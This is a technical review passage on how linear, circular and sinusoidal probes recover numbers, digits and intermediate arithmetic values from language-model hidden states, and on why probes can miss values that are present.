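Fu and colleagues describe this as a harder test than probing single-token numbers, because the last token does not determine the whole number. But 90% of the integers up to 999,999 have six digits, and Llama 3's tokenizer puts the last three of those digits in the final token. If the test numbers were spread evenly over the range, the probes could have scored well on the Llama models by reading the last token alone. Numbers with four or five digits would give a better test, because their last three digits span two tokens. The remainder after division by 7 depends on every digit, but the same models mostly scored at chance on it even for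 single-token numbers.

### Reading earlier chunks from the last token

Štefánik and colleagues tested whether the state of a number's last token also holds the number's earlier chunks. They took BBC news texts published after the models' training data ended and replaced the numbers with longer ones of two to six tokens. They then trained sinusoidal probes on the last token's state in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to recover the chunk one token back, two tokens back and so on.

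The probes recovered the immediately preceding chunk with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell steeply for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth chunk back. A model's last token can therefore hold several chunks, but not an indefinitely long number.

The chunks alone do not give the value. For 1234567, the calculation is

123 · 10⁴ + 456 · 10 + 7 = 1,234,567

The multipliers depend on the length of the last chunk. If the number ended in 78 instead of 7, the 456 would be multiplied by 100 instead of 10. A probe that recovers the value of every chunk must also recover this length, unless the experimenter takes it from the text, which is possible only if the number is written there.

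The model can still use distant chunks despite their low probe scores, because the state at each earlier token holds that token's chunk and attention can retrieve it for later calculations. A probe for a ten-digit number may therefore do better with the states from all its tokens than with the last token's state alone.

Štefánik and colleagues compared their probes with TunedLens, a general tool that translates hidden states into next-token predictions. For each layer, TunedLens learns a linear map that approximates the effect of all later layers, then applies the model's output matrix. It recovered number chunks from no more than two tokens back, with only about 50% accuracy, but recovered some ordinary words from five tokens back. Someone who relied on TunedLens would have concluded that hidden states lose information about numbers faster than information about words.

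The sinusoidal probes show that this conclusion is wrong, but comparing them with TunedLens does not show how much their waves contribute. TunedLens is trained to reproduce what the model will write next, while the probes were trained to identify chunks that the model had already read. Training an ordinary linear classifier on those same chunks would separate the effect of the waves from that of the training goal.

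### A value without a token

The 85 in the shop problem has no last token of its own, so the most natural place to look for it is just before the answer, 59. How much of the answer the model must have computed by that point depends on how it tokenizes numbers. Llama 3 writes 59 as one token, so it must have both digits by then. Mistral writes one digit per token, so it needs only the 5 and can compute the 9 in the next step.

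*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* tests how much of an answer a model prepares. Baeumel and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to add three-digit numbers, with either one token per number or one per digit. They chose the input and answer formats separately, which gave four combinations. Models that wrote digits wrote the units first, so each digit depended only on the input digits and carries already available.

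The team then trained a separate linear probe for each digit of the sum at the equals sign, before the model had written anything. They used the five most accurate versions of each model:

| Input | Answer | Model's own accuracy | Digits readable at the equals sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | units only |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | units only |
| Digits | Whole number | 98.9% | all three, by the last layer |
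| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | all three, by the last layer |

In the models that wrote digits, the probes for the tens and hundreds stayed near chance at every layer. Circular probes and small neural networks gave the same result. The input format did not affect which digits the probes could read. Baeumel and colleagues attribute the near-chance results to the training signal, which at each position directly rewards only the prediction of the next token, not the computation of later ones.

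Writing the units digit first makes this separation unusually clear. In the normal order, the leading digit can depend on a carry from the lower digits, so a model may also compute part of those digits before writing it. The uneven digit scores for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B in *The Lookahead Limitation* fit this explanation.

An intermediate value is even less necessary than the later digits of an answer, because no output token ever requires it. To write the 5 of 59 as the answer to 47 + 38 − 26, a model could compute the tens column as 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 and the units column as 7 + 8 − 6 = 9, which needs no carry. This also gives the 9, so even a model that writes 59 as one token can skip the intermediate value 47 + 38 = 85. Tokenization therefore affects how much of the answer is ready, but a model that writes whole numbers as single tokens may still not compute a complete intermediate value.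 In a model that writes single digits, the 8 of 85 may be readable before the answer and the 5 only partway through it.

### Whether the split also changes the code

Models trained on ordinary text can encode individual digits in similar ways whether their tokenizers give each digit its own token or group several digits into one. Levy and Geva's base-10 circular probes were about equally accurate on Llama 3 8B, which has multi-digit tokens, and Mistral 7B, which has one token per digit. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues found digit-specific pathways in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which have multi-digit tokens, and in Gemma 2, which has one token per digit.

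Models trained only on addition depend much more on tokenization. Fu and colleagues trained transformers of about 300 million parameters from scratch on problems of the form a + b = c. In one task, the inputs had up to nine digits and often filled several tokens. In the other, every input and sum was below 1,000 and had its own token. They trained each model twice with each of two optimizers, Muon and AdamW.

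| | Several tokens per number | One token per number |
|---|---|---|
| Periods in the embeddings | clear peaks tied to 2, 5 and 10 | vary with optimizer and starting weights |
| Linear probes for remainders | nearly perfect for 2, 5 and 10 | near chance |
| Circular probe for the last digit | 84% | 11% |

Multi-token addition led to the same structure with both optimizers. Single-token addition did not reliably produce readable circles with either optimizer. With Muon, the embeddings had peaks at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. With AdamW, one run eventually solved new sums and the other never did.

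Fu and colleagues explain the difference by the way chunks wrap around. If the chunks line up from the right, each chunk of the answer satisfies

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the input chunks and γᵢ is the carry, 0 or 1. In 1,047 + 2,985 = 4,032, the last chunks add up to 1,032, so the model has to write 032 and carry 1. A circle represents this naturally, because 1,032 and 32 are the same point on a circle of 1,000 steps. With one token per number, no sum ever passes 999, so the model never has to wrap around.

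The two tasks also differ in the size of the numbers, but a further experiment removes that difference. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. One split numbers into chunks of three digits, and the other gave most numbers a single token. Only the model with three-digit chunks developed readable remainders and the periods 2, 5 and 10.

But wrapping around is not enough to make remainders readable. When the team repeated six-digit addition in other number bases, remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 were readable in base 15, but none were readable in base 16, although its digits wrap around too. They attribute this to the factors of the base. Addition modulo 10 splits into independent problems modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and 5, but addition modulo 16 has no such split because 16 is a power of 2.

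A network can have irregular number embeddings and still compute a state from which a probe can read the digits of a sum. The single-token results are therefore compatible with those of *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, where writing whole numbers made all three digits readable. Fu and colleagues probed the embeddings, while Baeumel and colleagues probed the state at the equals sign and selected the most accurate models.

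The single-token results also do not carry over to Llama 3, whose embeddings for 0 to 999 have clear periods. Fu and colleagues found the same periods in a transformer they trained on ordinary text with Llama 3's tokenizer. When they replaced every number in that text with a random one, drawn according to how often each number originally appeared, the peaks at those periods remained but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. Circles that probes can read in single-token embeddings can therefore come from the contexts in which people write numbers, without any training on addition.

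## Regression, classification and how to score them

After choosing a token position and a layer, the designer of a probe has to choose the form of its output. Five forms are common for a value from 0 to 999. A regression returns one number. A single classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, one per integer. Three classifiers, one for each digit of the number, can instead choose among ten classes each. Three circular probes each return an angle for one digit. A sinusoidal probe scores all 1,000 integers, as the single classifier does, but builds their labels from waves.

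### What each output costs

The table gives the number of weights for a hidden state with 4,096 entries, leaving out constants such as b:

| Output | Weights | Can it return an integer absent from training? |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 4,096 | Yes |
| 1,000 classes | 4,096,000 | No |
| Three digits, ten classes each | 122,880 | Yes, if every digit occurs in every place in training |
| Three circles | 24,576 | Yes |
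| Labels from fixed waves | 819,200 | Yes |
| Labels from learned waves | 409,900 | Yes |

The probe with fixed waves uses 409,600 weights to compress the state to 100 numbers. In the formulas of Kadlčík and colleagues, each integer's list of waves is as long as the state, so compressing that list takes another 409,600 weights. The later version by Štefánik and colleagues learns its waves and replaces this second set of weights with 300 numbers.

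The number of examples per class matters as much as the number of weights. If 10,000 examples are spread evenly over the integers from 0 to 999, a thousand-class probe has ten examples of each integer, while a digit classifier has 1,000 examples of each digit in each place.

With very little data, it can help to reduce the state's dimension before fitting the probe. Feucht and colleagues describe a circular probe, taken from earlier work on cyclic concepts, that keeps only five principal components of the state, so each circle needs ten weights. This step discards directions with little variance, which may be the ones that encode a digit.

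Sinusoidal labels can also work with few examples. Štefánik and colleagues trained their newer probe on all months but one and tested it on the one left out. It identified 11 of the 12 months in every model. These scores are the best they obtained, and so are somewhat optimistic.

The outputs also differ in how they treat near misses. Suppose the true value is 480 and the probe returns one of three wrong numbers:

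| Measure of the error | 479 | 430 | 580 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the value | 1 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Wrong class out of 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong digits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared distance on the three circles | 0.76 | 4.00 | 0.38 |

If the true number is 480, a prediction of 479 is almost right when scored as a regression. It is the worst of the three predictions when scored with digit classifiers, because two digits are wrong. When digits are scored by their distance around a circle, 580 has the smallest error, because only one digit is wrong and it is off by one step.

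A sinusoidal probe uses the same loss function as the thousand-class probe, which ignores how close a wrong integer is to the right one. But its labels are similar for integers at similar positions in the waves, so when it is wrong, it tends to predict a neighbour of the right number or a number a whole period away.

### A more flexible map or a different target

When a linear regression probe performs poorly, researchers can replace it with a neural network or keep the probe linear and change the target. These remedies solve different problems. A neural network can fit a nonlinear encoding of the number, but it is still trained on the same loss, which may hardly depend on the digits of interest.

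Take the numbers from 100 to 999, spread evenly, with the logarithm as the target. The variance of log₂ v is about 0.72. A probe that reads the hundreds and tens digits perfectly, but knows nothing about the units digit, has a mean squared error of about 0.00017. That gives

R² = 1 − 0.00017 / 0.72 ≈ 0.9998

even though the probe finds the exact integer only about one time in ten. The units digit accounts for about one part in 4,200 of the variance. If the target is the raw value, its share is smaller still, at one part in 8,200.

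A network trained on either target barely reduces its loss by learning the units digit, however many hidden units it has. Penalizing the weights or stopping training early will usually reduce accuracy on that digit first. Zhu and colleagues found that a network had no clear advantage for log₂ v, but this is therefore only weak evidence about whether the exact digits are readable. By contrast, the loss of a classifier for the units digit depends only on that digit.

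Yuchi and colleagues similarly changed the target by training a linear classifier to compare two numbers directly. The classifier did better on pairs of close numbers than predicting each magnitude and comparing the predictions.

Some designs change both the map and the target. *States Hidden in Hidden States* (2024) uses a separate ten-way network for each digit of an intermediate result. The hidden layer's width is the square root of ten times the state's length, or about 202 units for a state with 4,096 entries. This gives each network about 830,000 weights, 20 times as many as a linear classifier. The study also includes a probe with no hidden layer, and only such a comparison can show whether the extra flexibility helps.

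### Four probes on the same sums

The most direct comparison of outputs is in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, by Sun, Stolfo and Sachan. They used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and writes one digit per token. The model added two three-digit numbers whose sum was below 1,000, and the probes read the model's state at the equals sign.

The target was the hundreds digit, because that is where the model went wrong. It made 3,329 errors on 319,972 sums, and all but one of them had a wrong hundreds digit. For the probes, Sun and colleagues selected 800 sums, with 100 for each hundreds digit from 2 to 9 in the model's answers and a balance of right and wrong answers. They used 70% for training and 30% for testing, and trained four probes at every layer:

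- The linear probe is a ridge regression that predicts the digit as a number and rounds it.
- The logistic probe computes ten linear scores and picks the highest.
- The circular probe maps the state to a point in the plane and reads its angle.
- The neural network has 512 hidden units and ten output scores.

They repeated the experiment on word problems that need only addition, adapted from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The model wrote its working as a series of equations, and the probes read the state at the equals sign of one equation per solution. This gave 685 steps, and 80% of them were used for training. In a third test, the model reasoned in free text. The probes had been trained only on bare sums of three- to five-digit numbers, and they read the state just before the result of each step.

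| Probe | Bare sums: model's digit | Written equations: model's digit | Free text: model's digit | Free text: correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | low at every layer | low at every layer | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Circular | about 92% | about 85% | 66.3% | 49.3% |
| Logistic | about 92% | about 92% | 87.0% | 64.1% |
| Neural network | about 92% | about 92% | 85.5% | 69.0% |

On bare sums, the accuracy of the three successful probes rose with depth and levelled off in the last four or five layers. On written equations, most of the rise came between layers 15 and 20. The free-text figures are for each probe's best layer, so they slightly overstate performance. Bare sums and written equations gave similar results in Phi-3, a model from a different developer.

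Nearly all the difference in performance came from switching from the linear to the logistic probe, which changes the target but keeps the map linear. Replacing the logistic probe with the network, which has the same target but a different map, made almost no difference for the model's own digit. On bare sums, the circular probe, with only two weights per entry of the state, did as well as the logistic probe and the network.

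The linear probe's failure is less informative than it looks. The probe had 560 training examples, far fewer than the state has entries, and only a light penalty on its weights. Rounding is also a harsh test, because errors with a standard deviation of one digit would give an R² of 0.81 but an accuracy of only about 38%. Sun and colleagues say that this probe recovered no meaningful information, but accuracy alone can't establish that.

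The circular probe's lower score on written equations may be partly due to its loss function. Sun and colleagues trained it on the difference between the predicted and true digits, on a scale from 0 to 10. For a true 9, a prediction of 0.2 is 1.2 steps away on the circle but counts as an error of 8.8. This hardly matters for bare sums, whose hundreds digits run from 2 to 9, but running totals in word problems can pass 1,000, so digits below 2 also occur. Levy and Geva's version avoids this problem because it fits the two coordinates of the digit's point on the circle. The 7-point gap is also uncertain, since the test set had only 137 steps and each score has a standard error of 2 to 3 points.

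Sun and colleagues also trained the probes to predict the correct digit instead of the model's own. The circular, logistic and neural-network probes exceeded 90% accuracy on bare sums and reached 80% to 90% on written equations. About half of the model's answers in these data were wrong, so a probe that only detected the answer the model was about to give would be right about half the time. The states must therefore contain other information about the correct digit.

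The probes may have read the inputs and done the addition themselves. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained networks to predict the digits of the two inputs from layer 5. Accuracy was between 88% and 100% for each digit, yet the correct digit of the sum was readable only in much deeper layers. This makes it unlikely that the probes did all of the addition. The test is not strict, because 560 examples may be enough to learn to read a digit but too few to learn addition. Sun and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result.

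### Order of magnitude first

Another target suits numbers that range over many orders of magnitude. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue and tried to predict the next number before the model wrote it. Their probe reads the last token's states from the final eight layers, joined into one vector of 32,768 entries. It splits the number y into an order of magnitude m and a scaled value r:

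m = ⌊log₁₀ |y|⌋ and r = y / 10^m

A number can be written as r × 10^m, where m is its order of magnitude. For 85, m = 1 and r = 8.5, and for 850, m = 2 and r is still 8.5. One network classifies m and another predicts r. The final prediction is an average over the three most likely values of m, weighted by their probabilities.

Piskorz and colleagues compared this design with ordinary networks on numbers between −1 and 1. The table gives the mean squared error for three targets: the model's output when it picks the most likely token at each step, and the mean and median of 100 sampled outputs.

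| Probe | Most likely output | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of magnitude first | 0.0150 | 0.0061 | 0.0058 |
| Network on the logarithm | 0.0400 | 0.0091 | 0.0101 |
| Network on the raw value | 0.0255 | 0.0092 | 0.0100 |

All the networks have one hidden layer of 512 units, so the new target probably accounts for much of the gain. But the new design contains two networks, and the score favours probes trained on raw values over those trained on logarithms.

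The classifier found the right order of magnitude in more than 90% of cases on data with mixed scales. The second network receives the scale 10^m as an input so that it can compensate when the classifier is wrong, but the published loss does not train it to do so. If the number is 99 and the classifier picks the hundreds, the loss still trains the network to return 9.9, which gives 990. Dividing the number by the chosen scale during training would give the intended target of 0.99.

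An earlier paper, *Estimating Numbers without Regression* (2023), describes a single neuron that detects one order of magnitude, hidden numbers between 1,000 and 10,000. Its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, was above 0.7. The neuron belongs to DExp, a model whose architecture was modified to predict numbers, so an ordinary language model may have no such neuron.

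Predicting the order of magnitude first doesn't make exact digits easier to learn. Among three-digit numbers, r is the value divided by 100, so the units digit still accounts for one part in 8,200 of its variance. For 47 + 38, predicting r could show that a state encodes a value near 85, but it is poorly suited to telling 85 from 84.

### Scores that disagree

Four imaginary probes show how far the usual scores can diverge. Each is tested once on every integer from 0 to 999:

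| Probe | R² | Median error | Exact accuracy | Hundreds, tens and units right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 too high | 0.99995 | 2 | 0% | 98%, 80%, 0% |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise a random integer | 0.80 | 0 | 90% | 91%, 91%, 91% |
| Always gives 5 as the units digit | 0.9999 | 2.5 | 10% | 100%, 100%, 10% |
| Always gives 5 as the hundreds digit | −0.02 | 250 | 10% | 10%, 100%, 100% |

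The first probe has the highest R² but never predicts the right integer. Its predictions are all off by just 2, but someone who saw only its exact accuracy would conclude that the state holds no number. The second probe is by far the best at predicting the exact integer, but its rare large errors lower its R² to 0.80. The last two probes have equal exact accuracy, but for opposite reasons.

A probe's results should therefore include R², median absolute error, exact accuracy and the accuracy for each digit. All four can be computed from a classifier's predicted integers or a regression's rounded predictions. The average signed error reveals a systematic offset such as the first probe's, and subtracting that average, measured on validation data, from the predictions would correct it.

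Accuracies for different targets also need a correction for chance, such as the κ that Fu and colleagues report:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

for T equally common classes. An accuracy of 92% gives a κ of 0.91 with eight classes but only 0.84 with two.

### Baselines

Computed values are rarely spread evenly. Across all pairs of three-digit numbers that add up to less than 1,000, always guessing 9 for the hundreds digit of the sum is right 23% of the time, the same rate as for the tens digit of two-digit sums. Sun and colleagues reduced this imbalance by selecting the same number of sums for each digit value in the model's answer.

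Balancing the data can also make a probe look more useful than it is. Sun and colleagues trained probes to detect whether the model's answer would be wrong. On balanced data, where guessing would be 50% accurate, most probes were more than 90% accurate on bare sums, and the best came close to 95%. But the model gets only 1.04% of all bare sums wrong, so always predicting "correct" would be 99% accurate on the full set. If a detector caught 95% of the errors and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct answers, only about one flag in six would be a real error.

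Another baseline is a guess from the visible input. Piskorz and colleagues' probe predicted the most likely output with a squared error of 0.015, against 0.273 for always guessing the average of the training data, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.95. Guessing the average of the numbers in the prompt gave an error of 0.065, which is already an R² of 0.76. For a word problem, similar baselines would be the largest input or a regression on all the inputs as they appear in the text.

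Testing a probe on integers absent from its training data guards against memorised values, but the probe can also learn the wording of the problems. A template such as "A shop has x pens, receives y and sells z" may produce similar intermediate values each time if its numbers always come from the same range. A random split puts copies of the template in both training and test data. Keeping whole templates out of the training data prevents this overlap. Sun and colleagues put their error detectors through an even stricter test. Detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate on the written equations, nearly as accurate as detectors trained on those equations.

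Training a probe on labels shuffled within each template measures how much the wording alone contributes to the score. The shuffled labels keep the template's usual range of values but no longer match the individual problems, so the probe can score above chance only by using information about the template.

To test for both shortcuts at once, a designer can divide the integers and the templates into five groups each. Each round tests on problems from one integer group and one template group, and trains only on problems whose value and template both come from the other groups. Covering every combination takes 25 rounds. If the problems are spread evenly, each round uses 64% of them for training and 4% for testing.

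## When a failed probe misses a number that is there

Suppose a model solves the shop problem correctly, and a probe for 85 fails on every hidden state it reads. It is tempting to conclude that the model never held 85. That conclusion needs five premises:

- The probe read the token position and layer where the value was.
- Its target suited the code.
- The value's part of the state was large enough to stand out from the context.
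- The probe had enough examples, both to learn the code and to reveal a partial success.
- The test numbers and problem templates were similar enough to the training ones.

If any of them is false, a probe may fail on a state that does hold the value (a false negative). Štefánik and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy of their best probe as a lower bound on how accurately a model represents numbers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives failures more weight, arguing that the failure of every attempted probe is strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent. This evidence is stronger the more the attempts differ. Twenty linear regressions onto the raw value at the same token share the same assumptions, so the last nineteen add little.

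### Looking in the wrong place

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chains such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, and told it to give the last variable's value immediately. Linear classifiers applied to the later-layer states of the prompt's last token recovered the first value and the final answer, but hardly any of the values in between, although the model solved 65.2% of the five-step problems. Yu concluded that the model rarely computes these values and may be guessing from experience.

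The readable first value is a control, since it shows that the probe can recover a number at that position. The method can also find intermediate values, which were readable at the same token in a Mistral model specially trained to solve such problems without written steps. But neither control covers other positions, and the prompted model could have worked out D at the end of D's own line, where Yu did not look.

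Probing a single layer is just as risky. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) used the logit lens, which applies a model's output matrix to a hidden state and ranks the possible tokens. In LLaMA 3.2-3B, the intermediate result of a calculation was the top-ranked token at some layer for 63.6% of 4,401 prompts. Those layers ranged from 16 to 27, so a search that stopped at layer 15 would have found none of these results.

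The value may even appear at tokens unrelated to the problem. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) decoded hidden calculations from meaningless filler tokens. In one task, DeepSeek V3 had to solve a system of equations that required an unstated value halfway through. That value was among the two highest-ranked numbers in 82.1% of examples. A probe that read only the numerals in the question could have missed it.

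### Two linear probes and two codes

Two constructed examples show how completely a probe can miss a number when its target is mismatched. In both, x runs from 0 to 99 and the state contains no noise.

In the first, the state is only the period-10 circle, with the coordinates cos(36° · x) and sin(36° · x). The best linear regression onto x is

x̂ = 49.5 − cos(36° · x) − 3.08 · sin(36° · x)

All its predictions lie between 46.3 and 52.7. For 85 it gives 50.5, and it gives the same for 5, 15 and every other number ending in 5. The predictions have a variance of 5.24 and the numbers themselves a variance of 833.25, so

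R² = 5.24 / 833.25 = 0.006

Yet a linear classifier can read the last digit of each of the hundred numbers. If class k has weights cos(36° · k) and sin(36° · k), its score for the number x is cos(36° · (x − k)), which is highest when k is the last digit of x.

In the second example, the state is x itself. Regression onto x is now perfect, and the classifier for the last digit fails. Each of its ten scores, w_k · x + b_k, is a straight line in x. Each line can be the highest on only one stretch of the number line, so there are at most ten stretches, each with its own digit as the answer. A stretch of L consecutive integers contains at most (L + 9)/10 numbers with a given last digit. Ten stretches that cover 100 integers therefore give at most

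(100 + 10 · 9) / 10 = 19

correct answers. A classifier reaches 19 if it answers 0 for the numbers 0 to 10, 1 for 11 to 21 and so on, up to 8 for 88 to 98 and 9 for 99. It would give 7 as the last digit of 85. A standard way to fit a classifier is to put the boundaries halfway between the class averages, which here run from 45 to 54. That classifier gets only 10 right, the same as guessing.

| State | Linear regression onto x | Linear classifier for the last digit |
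|---|---|---|
| Period-10 circle | R² of 0.006 | 100 of 100 right |
| x itself | R² of 1 | at most 19 of 100 right |

More data would not help in either case. Real states are less extreme, but Kadlčík and colleagues and *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* both found that the choice of target also made a large difference there when they compared several probes on the same states.

### A strong period that a linear probe can't read

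Even with a suitable target, a probe can fail if other variation obscures the signal. Fu and colleagues prove a theorem about this for linear probes that read x modulo T, the remainder when x is divided by T. When T = 10, the remainder is the last digit of x.

The theorem sorts the embeddings of N numbers into T classes by remainder. Let μ_r be the average embedding in class r, and μ the average over all numbers. Two matrices describe the spread:

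S_B = average over classes of (μ_r − μ)(μ_r − μ)ᵀ

S_W = average over numbers of (h − μ_r)(h − μ_r)ᵀ

The between-class scatter S_B measures how far apart the class averages are, and the within-class scatter S_W measures how much numbers with the same remainder differ. The diagonal entries of S_B add up to Φ_T/N, where Φ_T is the spectrum's total strength at period T and its fractions.

According to the theorem, if there is no strength at these periods (Φ_T is zero), all the class averages coincide and no linear probe can beat chance. This wording is slightly too general, because the claim holds for a regression or logistic regression fitted to all the numbers but not for every linear probe. Suppose 0 and 2 lie at −1 and 1 on a line, while 1 and 3 both lie at 0. The even and odd averages are equal, but a threshold set by hand at 0.5, with "even" above it, classifies three of the four numbers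 correctly.

The other half of the theorem says that strength is not sufficient. Φ_T can be as large as one likes while the best linear classifier stays as close to chance as one likes. The proof puts each number on a line:

h = A · (x mod T) + B · ⌊x/T⌋

A sets the distance between the class averages, and therefore Φ_T, while B only spreads out the numbers within each class. Once B is larger than (T − 1) · A, the classes alternate along the line, and the earlier limit on stretches applies to a classifier again. With T = 10, A = 1 and B = 10, h equals x, so the example with 19 correct answers is a special case.

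That special case also shows that Φ_T measures something different from a visible peak. When the state is x itself, Φ₁₀ is well above zero, but the spectrum falls smoothly from long periods to short ones, with no peak at 10. Evidence that a clear peak can be unreadable comes from the transformer and the LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained on the same text. They also trained Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design with a simpler, linear memory. All the networks had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in their embeddings of the integers from 0 to 999.

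| Embeddings | κ for odd or even | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | chance | chance |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85% | 39% |

The LSTM's embeddings had a larger Φ₁₀ than the transformer's. What differed was the best ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any single direction v:

λ = max (vᵀ S_B v) / (vᵀ S_W v)

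This ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM. The LSTM's within-class variance was also uneven, 8,569 times as large in the widest direction as in the narrowest. Fu and colleagues show that Φ_T confines λ only to a range whose upper end is the lower end multiplied by T − 1 and by this unevenness. For the LSTM's last digit, the upper end is about 77,000 times the lower, so we can infer almost nothing about readability from the spectrum. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced the unevenness to 1,048 and made the remainders partly readable.

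A spectrum can also show a clear peak where a probe fails, because the spectrum pools all thousand numbers, while the probe has to classify each number from its own embedding. Suppose one entry of the embedding contains a wave of period 10 whose amplitude is a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. Over 1,000 numbers, its peak will be about eleven times as strong as the neighbouring periods, but the best possible guess at the last digit from that entry is right only about 12% of the time. A probe can average out the noise over many such entries if the noise is independent between them, but not if it lies mainly along the same directions as the signal.

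### Whether such a number counts as held

The LSTM must hold the last digit in one sense, because each integer has its own embedding and a lookup table with a thousand rows could return the digit without error. That sense is too broad to be useful, since a thousand random vectors would hold the last digit equally well.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test, now common in neuroscience. A pattern of activity represents something if researchers can reliably decode that thing from the pattern and if changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. With linear probes, the LSTM's embeddings fail the first condition. Fu and colleagues suggest that these embeddings contain little about numbers beyond how often each one occurs in text. Those frequencies alone, without any model, have the same spectral peaks and are just as unreadable to a linear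 probe. If so, the probe was largely right and the peak was misleading, which makes the LSTM a doubtful example of a false negative.

The transformer with readable remainders also learned addition faster when Fu and colleagues gave two of their models further training. It had first been trained on ordinary text, and it learned six-digit and nine-digit addition markedly faster than the model first trained on text with its numbers replaced at random. The second model's remainders are unreadable, although it has spectral peaks. The random replacements also removed everything else the text could teach about numbers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of readable remainders.

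The stricter test can miss a number that the model uses, because what researchers can decode depends on their decoder. OLMo 2 32B adds almost without error, even though the sinusoidal probe performs poorly on its embeddings. Lampinen and colleagues describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The numbers would determine every result, but a probe without the key could not decode them. Language models are unlikely to learn anything so elaborate, but the example shows that a system can use a number that outside observers cannot decode.

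For intermediate values, it matters in practice whether the state holds 85 in a form that later layers can use. A failed probe is evidence against this only if the probe could have detected 85 in such a form.

### A copied digit hidden by its context

A value can matter to a network and still account for little of its activity. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a small network that perfectly learned both an easy and a hard property of its inputs. In the layer before the output, the easy property explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, measured as the R² from regressing the layer's states on each property's values. The network's last step is linear, so a linear probe could read both properties. Principal component analysis mostly reveals the easy one, and reducing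 the state to its top five components before probing could discard the hard one.

The signals in language models can be much weaker than 5%. Merin (2026), in the preprint *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, looks for about the simplest value possible, the last digit of a number copied from the question. The prompts are school word problems followed by "Answer:", and the probes read the last prompt token. The two Ouro models run the same layers up to four times, and the two Qwen2.5 models are ordinary transformers. All four give each digit its own token.

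The standard probe was a ten-class logistic regression on 256 principal components, tested on templates that were not in its training data. In Ouro-1.4B, its accuracy was perfect on the digit's own token but at chance from three tokens later.

Merin then made ten versions of each question that differ only in that one digit, and subtracted their average state from each. In the formula for the hidden state, this removes the context:

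h_v − h̄ = A · (c(v) − c̄) + (e_v − ē)

Here the bars mark averages over the ten versions. The context u cancels because it is the same in all of them. Merin trained the same kind of probe on these differences and again tested it on unfamiliar templates. The table gives accuracies, with chance at 0.10 and averages over layers marked "avg.":

| Probe and training data | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B |
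|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences, 77 questions | 0.88 avg. | 0.85 avg. | 0.92–0.97 | 0.79 avg. |
| Single prompts, 77 questions | 0.12–0.14 | 0.13–0.27 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.14–0.17 |
| Single prompts, 5,249 questions | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Single prompts, 45,249 questions | not tested | 0.52 | not tested | 0.31 |

The probe failed because the signal was weak, not because the code was mismatched. Both probes have the same ten classes and the same linear map. If the digit's code were unsuitable for a linear classifier, as in the example where the state is x itself, subtracting a fixed vector from all ten versions would not make it readable.

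Merin also measured the signal directly in Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that, along the nine directions that encode the digit, the digit's variance was only 0.09% to 0.37% of the context's. If signal and context were spread evenly over those directions and a probe could use only them, its best accuracy would be between 11% and 13%. The standard probe's accuracy of 12% to 14% is about what such a weak signal allows.

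The digit lay along busy directions, which might also explain why the probe missed it, but directions fitted to shuffled digit labels were busy too. Replacing the digit with one of ten random words changed the state much more, along equally busy directions, and the standard probe then identified the word with an accuracy of 0.24 to 0.74. Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results. In Ouro-2.6B, the random words fell along quieter directions, so the comparison with the digit is less clean.

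More training data helped, but slowly. Averaged over layers and probes, the last doubling of the training set added less than 0.01 to accuracy on test questions from the original collection. The highest single-prompt accuracy, 0.52, came from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and no other layer of that model exceeded 0.29. The 0.52 may be slightly too high, because Merin chose the best layer using the test questions.

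Probes fail partly because the questions are unfamiliar. On bare sums such as "What is 247 plus 580?", where only the numbers vary, the standard probe read both inputs at the last token with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00 in Ouro-1.4B. For word problems, a better decoder could use the rest of the state to estimate the context and subtract it. Merin calculates that such a decoder would reach 0.53 to 0.73 in Qwen2.5-1.5B if new templates varied as the training templates did. It actually reached 0.12 to 0.14, because new templates moved the states in directions not seen with the training templates. Unfamiliar numbers can make a probe fail just as completely, as they do for an ordinary classifier with one class per integer.

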